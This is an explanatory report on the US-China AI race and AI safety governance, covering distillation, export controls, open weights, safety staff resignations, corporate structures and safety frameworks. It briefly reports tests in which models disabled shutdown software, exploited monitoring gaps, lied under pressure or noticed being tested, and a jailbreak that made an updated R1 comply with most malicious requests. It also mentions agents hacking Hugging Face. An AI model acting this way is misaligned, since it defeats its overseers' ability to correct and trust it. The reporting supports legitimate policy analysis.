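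In private, Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating. At talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete, a US official told Reuters. The same official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits V3 and R1 better, because ordinary engineering explains much of the saving. It is still unclear which view fits the 2026 models.

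The agencies want American companies to share intelligence about suspicious accounts, which would be a modest example of the cooperation between rivals that Karnofsky hoped for. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

### How cautious Chinese developers are

The soft pressure that Karnofsky described reached China. In December 2024, the month of V3's release, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for severe risks and to be more open about what the models could do. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compared these commitments to those made by leading developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Z.AI, then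 called Zhipu, had also signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, co-published a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

DeepSeek's practice changed more slowly than its promises. It released V3 and R1 without publishing any tests for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tried a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals) on an updated R1. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. That difference is too large to be explained by the US government's interest in American models winning. The same month, DeepSeek included a safety evaluation with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper.

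By late 2026 DeepSeek had gone further and commissioned an outside assessment of its V4 Pro model from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests. DeepSeek agreed to the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Those are good terms by industry standards, given that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

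AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. But the model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. People who worry about misalignment look for these kinds of behaviour. American models have shown similar behaviour in tests, so the findings alone do not show that DeepSeek's model is fundamentally different.

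Judging by what it had published, DeepSeek fitted the description "incautious" better in January 2025 than in 2026, when it would be unfair to call it indifferent to safety. It seems to have faced real but weak pressure to regulate itself. Karnofsky expected companies that refused to do so to put off employees and investors, but DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, its chief executive had said that the problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips. R1 also became enormously popular despite the lack of safety testing.

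### The American lead in months

People who follow the competition closely put the American lead at six to nine months in the second half of 2026. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). McGuire said six to eight, and Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, said six to nine.

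That gap is no shorter than it was in January 2025, when DeepSeek was four to seven months behind the models it matched. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) had predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year.

A constant lead in months means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If AI time horizons double every 210 days, as they used to, a developer six months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can. With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead means tasks 3.2 times as long, and a nine-month lead means tasks 5.7 times as long. This assumes that both countries' models follow the same curve.

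Test results vary widely around the average. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Their tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a working attack from a known software vulnerability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

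By October the Chinese models looked much closer. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on a general index by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, and that DeepSeek came second in a cybersecurity ranking. The tests were different, so this does not mean that Chinese developers closed the gap in three months.

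Some Chinese developers may not be aiming at the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that chip shortages and Beijing's priorities have led them to compete in other ways. Reuters found the government promoting distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories. Rankings of the most capable models don't measure how well developers with those goals are doing, and the picture of a single race doesn't fit them.

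### The American lead in computing power

The American advantage in computing power is far larger. Wang puts it at roughly seven to one, and Parrack puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

The gap between the largest American and Chinese data centres is even wider. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated the capacity of Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). They counted cooling units on satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the central estimate.

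A six-month lag may seem surprisingly short for a country with a ninth of the computing power. If both sides put the same share of their chips into training one model, the computing power needed to reach a given capability would have to fall roughly ninefold in six months. Better algorithms are unlikely to account for all of that.

American and Chinese companies probably don't put the same share of their computing power into their best models. American companies need much of theirs to serve customers and run experiments, while a Chinese company can concentrate on a single strong model. Followers also save money because the leaders have already found out which ideas work, and distillation reduces their costs further. The lead in months measures the gap between each side's best models, while the lead in computing power also counts chips available for other uses.

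That second kind of advantage could become more important. Parrack argues that once AI systems do much of the research, more chips will mean more AI researchers, more simultaneous experiments, and more AI workers across the economy. If that is right, the lead in months could grow without any new American breakthrough. Distillation works in the opposite direction, because followers can use the outputs of each improved leading model to train better models of their own.

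### Chip export controls

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China mainly to slow the country's progress in AI. Of all the measures taken against Chinese developers, these controls come closest to what Karnofsky called containment. But they apply to careful and reckless Chinese companies alike, whereas he divided developers by how seriously they took misalignment.

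The export controls did not stop DeepSeek from training V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. They have been better at limiting scale. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

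Chinese companies can also use American chips outside China. The White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Washington can also weaken its own restrictions by allowing more chip exports. Exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In November 2026 the administration announced it would tighten the restrictions again.

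The controls have probably kept the gap from closing, though nobody can show how far Chinese developers would have got without them. Chinese developers have still built models within a year of the frontier, and the controls have no effect on models that have already been published.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can close an abusive customer's account, add a filter or withdraw the model. It has no such control over copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. If researchers find a hidden flaw a year later, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

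Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, until it stops refusing them. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training. McGuire expects the danger to become significant once open-weight models can hack into companies on their own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can.

Watching the developers is no longer enough to contain AI systems. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one skips the safety work, and open weights add everyone who can run and modify the model to that group. A misaligned system might keep running elsewhere even if its developer wanted to shut it down.

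Hardware still limits who can run these models. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American companies. Governments could therefore ask cloud providers to watch for dangerous uses. Such monitoring would become harder if smaller models reached the same abilities. The gap of six to nine months between closed and open models also gives defenders some time to prepare, because they can see what the best closed models do before an open model can do it.

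There is still a serious case for open weights, because they cost users less, let users adapt models to their needs and let outside researchers examine them without a company's permission. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", arguing that these would drive innovation abroad and leave the field to China. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that it had never called for a ban on open weights. McGuire said that nobody in Washington was pushing for one and that the debate was about Chinese models in particular.

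Some American companies rely on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company used Alibaba's Qwen heavily because it was good, fast and cheap. By July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models such as Kimi K3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

McGuire thought K3 was probably the best open-weight model at the time, but Western companies also publish weights. The French developer Mistral has released them for many of its models, and OpenAI released them for gpt-oss. Such models may reduce American dependence on Chinese developers, but they don't help with containment, because published weights can't be recalled, even if the developer is American.

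A developer that wants to publish weights responsibly has to check them first. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous in biology and hacking as the company could make it, to see what an attacker might achieve. It concluded that even this copy stayed below its threshold for high risk. Any developer could run the same kind of test. But the result covers only the methods the testers knew about, and attackers can keep trying new ones on the same weights for years.

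## Safety staff who left and company structures meant to protect safety

A company cannot take back weights it has published or undo the harm from a dangerous system it released too early, so it matters a great deal who makes these decisions and what they stand to gain. Karnofsky hoped that some developers would have leaders and governance that allowed them to make hard choices against their commercial interest. Since 2024, many of the companies' safety staff have left, and several have explained why. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual legal structures meant to stop investors from making the final decisions.

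### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after setting it up.

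Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike was much more critical, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (The National, 2024) reported that his disagreements with the company's leaders had reached a breaking point and that he called for a change of culture. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and promised that the company would do it.

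About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Once OpenAI closed the team, it could no longer argue that it still had three years to deliver the rest.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded because OpenAI based it on the computing power it had in 2023. If that total later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total. Even so, OpenAI let the promise lapse. Karnofsky had thought companies would find public commitments hard to break, but OpenAI didn't obviously lose customers or investors over this one.

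### Later departures and reorganisations at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly, according to the blog post *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had studied policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Brundage thought his research could have more impact outside the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, but he did not accuse OpenAI of pushing him out. The company said it supported his decision.

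OpenAI disbanded a third group, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026, 16 months after creating it, and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems who had defended the company's shorter tests, left later that year. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was then bringing its safety and research work closer together, which the company said would give safety a "more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

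That explanation may be sincere. A separate safety team can produce excellent papers that the people planning launches never read, and moving its members onto the teams that build the models could give them more say. But it also makes them answer to managers who have products to ship. It also makes it harder for outsiders to see how much safety work continues, because they can no longer ask about a separate team's size and budget.

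Not everyone who left blamed OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over its alignment work after Leike left, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and had not left over a lack of support for that research at OpenAI.

### The resignations of 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an equally serious incident.

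Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the post, which had more than 150 million views within two days.

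Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This makes it hard to accuse him of protecting his own wealth, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Forlini (2026) criticised him for frightening the public without saying what anyone should do.

Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that senior employees at AI developers are generally more worried than junior ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Within days, Anthropic's chief executive,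 Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. He had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

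Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees regular failures, which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also warned that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them.

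OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson had described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, so the two sides disagreed less about intentions than about whether improvements made between launches could ever be enough.

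### Where they went

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* followed several of the people who left OpenAI in 2024. The table adds others.

| Person | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence, a rival developer |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
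| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Independent policy research |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, November 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Left the industry |

Four of the seven joined or founded another AI developer. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Former OpenAI staff also founded Anthropic in 2021, having left over concerns that included governance.

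A careful researcher who moves from one developer to another may make the new employer safer and the old one less safe. Someone who founds a company adds another racer, and so another chance that somebody skips the safety work. Sutskever said his company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. That keeps it out of the race to release products, but it is still another project trying to build the most powerful systems.

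Brundage and Benton made a different choice. METR had recently examined the Hugging Face incident, and an evaluator can publish findings that a company's own staff might have to keep confidential. But evaluators depend on companies for access, so people who leave to hold companies to account still need the cooperation of colleagues who stayed.

### What the departures show

Departures are easier to count than the safety work that continues after them, and a company could lose its best-known safety researchers and still have more people working on safety than before. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working mainly on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate depends on whom he counted. It suggests that departures of safety staff exceeded hiring in the first half of 2024, but it doesn't cover the next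 two years, when the company grew enormously.

Some turnover is also normal in a field where rivals offer researchers very high pay. At least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025*. Published accounts probably overrepresent unhappy departures, because people who leave contentedly rarely write about it.

A former employee's silence is weak evidence that they were content. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. Altman apologised after Vox revealed the terms, and OpenAI released former employees from them.

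The best evidence that safety staff lacked influence comes from Leike and Robinson, who had both led the work they described. Leike's complaint about computing power also fits what other people told Fortune. Coxon was building more capable models, not running safety tests, so his resignation is weak evidence of how much influence Anthropic's safety team had. But it shows that the worry had spread well beyond that team.

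Coxon had more public influence in the week after he left than he could have had by staying. It is less clear that he caused the calls for a slowdown that followed. The chief executives had other reasons to speak, since Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said days earlier that AI was entering a frightening phase, and the Hugging Face attack was already known. His post probably made it harder for them to say nothing.

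### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies, as Coxon did. In his open letter, which Transformer published on 8 October 2026, he admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Karnofsky had similarly warned about safety work done mainly to sell a product. Bengio also rejected each company's claim that it has to develop the technology first because only it will deploy it morally.

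Bengio had an interest in the answer, since he was also recruiting. He runs LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that will not scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Karnofsky makes the opposite case, expecting only a slight slowdown if the careful people leave. Events in late September partly supported him. OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Researchers who had already left could not have raised those concerns. Hubinger and Marks also showed that employees can warn the public without resigning, although their warnings probably got more attention because Coxon had just quit.

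Both men could be right, because they are thinking about different numbers of people leaving. One researcher leaving probably changes little, since the company can hire another. If most of the worried staff left together, and Marks is right that the senior people worry most, the company would lose much of its experience and might well slow down. But it might instead carry on with the people who worried least.

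Coxon told Time that many of his former colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. That is reasonable for one person who cannot stop the race, but if thousands of skilled people reason this way, they supply the labour that keeps it going. Bengio's argument is much stronger as a proposal for joint action than as career advice for a single researcher.

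### OpenAI's nonprofit and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and limited how much investors could earn. In principle, the board could put the public interest ahead of profit.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had not cited a safety dispute, so this was not a clean test of whether they could stop a dangerous project. It did show that a board with full legal authority can be forced to back down if staff and investors are ready to go elsewhere,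 and that a threat to leave together can work, though these employees used it to bring back the chief executive.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may legally weigh a public mission against profit. The nonprofit would have given up control under the plan. Critics objected, and in June 2025 a report called *The OpenAI Files* collected concerns about the company's governance, leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

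By then OpenAI had dropped the most disputed part of its restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. It announced the change in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the plan in court. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest.

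The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. These protections are strong on paper, but at the start nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

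The restructuring is a clear example of a changed decision, since OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control and then kept it. But the pressure came largely from two state governments, which could apply it only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a less certain example. Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI credited its researchers' concerns. This shows that people inside the company could stop a launch, but they might have done so without the Foundation or its committee.

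### Anthropic's trust and the founders' vote

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some protection from lawsuits if they put safety ahead of shareholders' returns. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees whose special class of shares lets them elect some of the directors. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally a majority of three. Anthropic said it designed the arrangement to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

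By October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four. One of those four was vacant, so the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided any vote that split the trust's appointees from the other three directors.

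The stock-market filing of 26 October kept the trust's right to elect a majority of directors and gave the founders additional voting power. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic proposed five classes of shares, only one of them for sale to the public. The seven founders jointly control one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of the trust's directors. They keep this vote even if they give away most of their wealth, but lose it once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

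The founders can therefore elect the other three directors. If they can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. One of the trust's four seats has a special status: the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its attempt to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee does so, the company's employees decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

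That seat could matter a great deal, because the trust needs all four seats to outvote the founders' three directors. Employees might support a cautious trustee, because many of them seem to fear the technology. But they are also partly paid in shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board.

The founders' share stops outside investors from forcing the company to move faster. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the arrangement could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns but also concentrates authority in a small group. If the founders make a mistake, or competition gradually changes what they consider acceptable, the share offers no protection, and only the trust is in a position to overrule them.

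So far, the trust's visible decisions have been appointments. The directors it has appointed are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. They know how to run large companies and have reputations to protect, which may make them harder to pressure. None of them made a career in AI safety. Anthropic originally described the trustees as having expertise in that field among others, but the four serving in October 2026 were a global health specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. The global health specialist, Neil Shah, chairs the trust and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded.

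There is no known case of the trust stopping a release or overruling Amodei. It may have had an effect anyway, because managers can drop a plan they expect the board to reject without outsiders finding out. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how easily shareholders could change it. The trust has not faced a public conflict like the one OpenAI's board lost in 2023. If its directors ever try to delay a profitable model against the founders' wishes, they will need the vacant seat filled and the employees' support.

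## How safety frameworks spread and were revised

Safety frameworks are meant to define in advance which launches are too dangerous for a board or trust to allow. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by early 2026 another 11 companies had adopted similar ones, according to GovAI. This looks like the soft pressure Karnofsky hoped for, though governments were also asking for these documents in those years. A company can also publish a framework without changing how it builds or releases its models.

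### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks share a basic design. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the more detailed, and its treatment of biological weapons shows the steps:

1. Threat model. OpenAI works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One possibility is that a would-be terrorist gets the expertise to make a known biological weapon.
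2. Capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives somebody with basic technical training meaningful help in making such a weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.
3. Evaluation. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which scores will count as a warning. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because attackers may find ways around refusals. It can also order slower studies, such as laboratory trials.
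4. Required safeguard. A High model needs protection against misuse before release, and its weights need protection against theft. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.
5. Decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

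Each company judges itself at nearly every step. OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and evaluators are "available and feasible". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is vaguer about the final step. A member of GovAI's team complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

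### Imitation, summits and laws

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

OpenAI's frameworks contain written evidence of borrowing. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. It also credited Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track, so ideas did not come only from the most cautious companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that it published in May 2026, credits METR, which has never built a frontier model, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. Anthropic then showed that a developer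 would adopt the idea.

Governments were also involved from the start. Before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI replied that it was working on one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit opened in Seoul.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The commitments were voluntary, but they had a deadline and governments were watching. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in the weeks before the Paris summit, which suggests that they were responding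 to the deadline and not simply copying Anthropic.

Legal requirements have since become a third reason the frameworks look alike. California and the European Union now require large developers to publish them, and METR (2025) offers a free template based mainly on the EU's code of practice. A newcomer may therefore publish a framework today without any pressure from its peers.

The evidence that companies imitated Anthropic is therefore strongest for OpenAI in 2023 and weaker for each later group. Anthropic may still deserve some indirect credit, because governments could ask for frameworks more easily once a company had shown what one looked like.

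### Companies that adopted late or not at all

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the 12 companies that had frameworks before Anthropic's revision of February 2026. Six of the original Seoul signatories are missing: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Z.AI. Some of these weren't trying to build frontier models, but Mistral and Z.AI publish the weights of capable models. No Chinese company is on the list, although several had signed the Chinese industry's own commitments.

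xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and published its framework in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4. One condition for releasing a model was that it should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. That is a definite number, which many frameworks lack, but it is hard to see how a model that lies 40% of the time could reassure anyone worried about misalignment.

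Karnofsky expected companies that refused to regulate themselves to have some trouble with employees and investors. xAI raised $12 billion in 2024 without even a draft framework. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both founded by former OpenAI leaders, are not on METR's list, and each raised about $2 billion in 2025. Neither had released a frontier model by then, so investors may have thought a framework could wait. Still, there was no visible penalty in these companies' fundraising for not having one.

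### What the revisions changed

All the leading companies have rewritten their safety frameworks. The changes at OpenAI, Google and Meta were mixed, though critics often describe any deletion as a retreat.

| Revision | Added | Dropped or narrowed | Role of rivals' weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards against misaligned models; a threshold for AI that improves itself | Persuasion; the threshold for self-replication | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, under conditions |
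| Google, September 2025 and April 2026 | Manipulation; internal use of models that speed up AI research; earlier warning levels; stronger security | Misalignment as a separate category, now merged with AI research | Google may count them when judging the risk of misuse or theft |
| Meta, April 2026 | Loss of control; published safety reports | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |

Some of OpenAI's deletions were clarifications. It removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had never affected what the company did. It also split a broad category called model autonomy into three abilities that need different tests: AI self-improvement, acting alone over long periods, and self-replication.

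But only self-improvement kept a threshold that triggers safeguards. OpenAI promised to study the other two instead, arguing that the threats were not yet well enough understood. That may be true, but an AI system that can copy itself and resist shutdown is close to what Karnofsky feared most, so for his purposes the change weakened the framework.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that usage policies were a better way to deal with it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". Five months after OpenAI's change, Google, by contrast, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

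OpenAI had removed manipulation from its framework in a voluntary revision, but the subject returned in May 2026. The company's second framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control because the EU's code requires it to. It also counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties. The practical effect on manipulation may be modest, since OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

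The April 2025 revision strengthened OpenAI's framework on an important risk, that a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company. The old version said almost nothing about this, and the new one discusses it prominently. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the change and described the new structure as more sensible. But it judged the proposed safeguards inadequate and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

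Google's April 2026 revision mostly strengthened its safety framework. It added warning levels that apply before a model could cause severe harm. One covers models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. Google also raised the protection it recommends for models that could help with serious misuse, adding measures against insider threats, such as background checks. A GovAI team member found the definition of the stealth level notably vague, and it isn't clear which tests Google would use to decide that a model had reached it.

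Meta replaced its first framework the same month. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new one applies to both open and closed models and adds a section on loss of control. Meta will also publish a report on each major model, explaining why it released the model and where its tests fell short. Anthropic had promised comparable reports six weeks earlier. Meta may have been imitating Anthropic, or it may have been responding to the EU's code, which requires developers to report on their models' risks.

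Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in the same February revision, and GovAI worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Google and Meta both revised their frameworks within two months, and neither announced that it was weakening its promises.

### When a rival is less careful

Under OpenAI's 2025 revision, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

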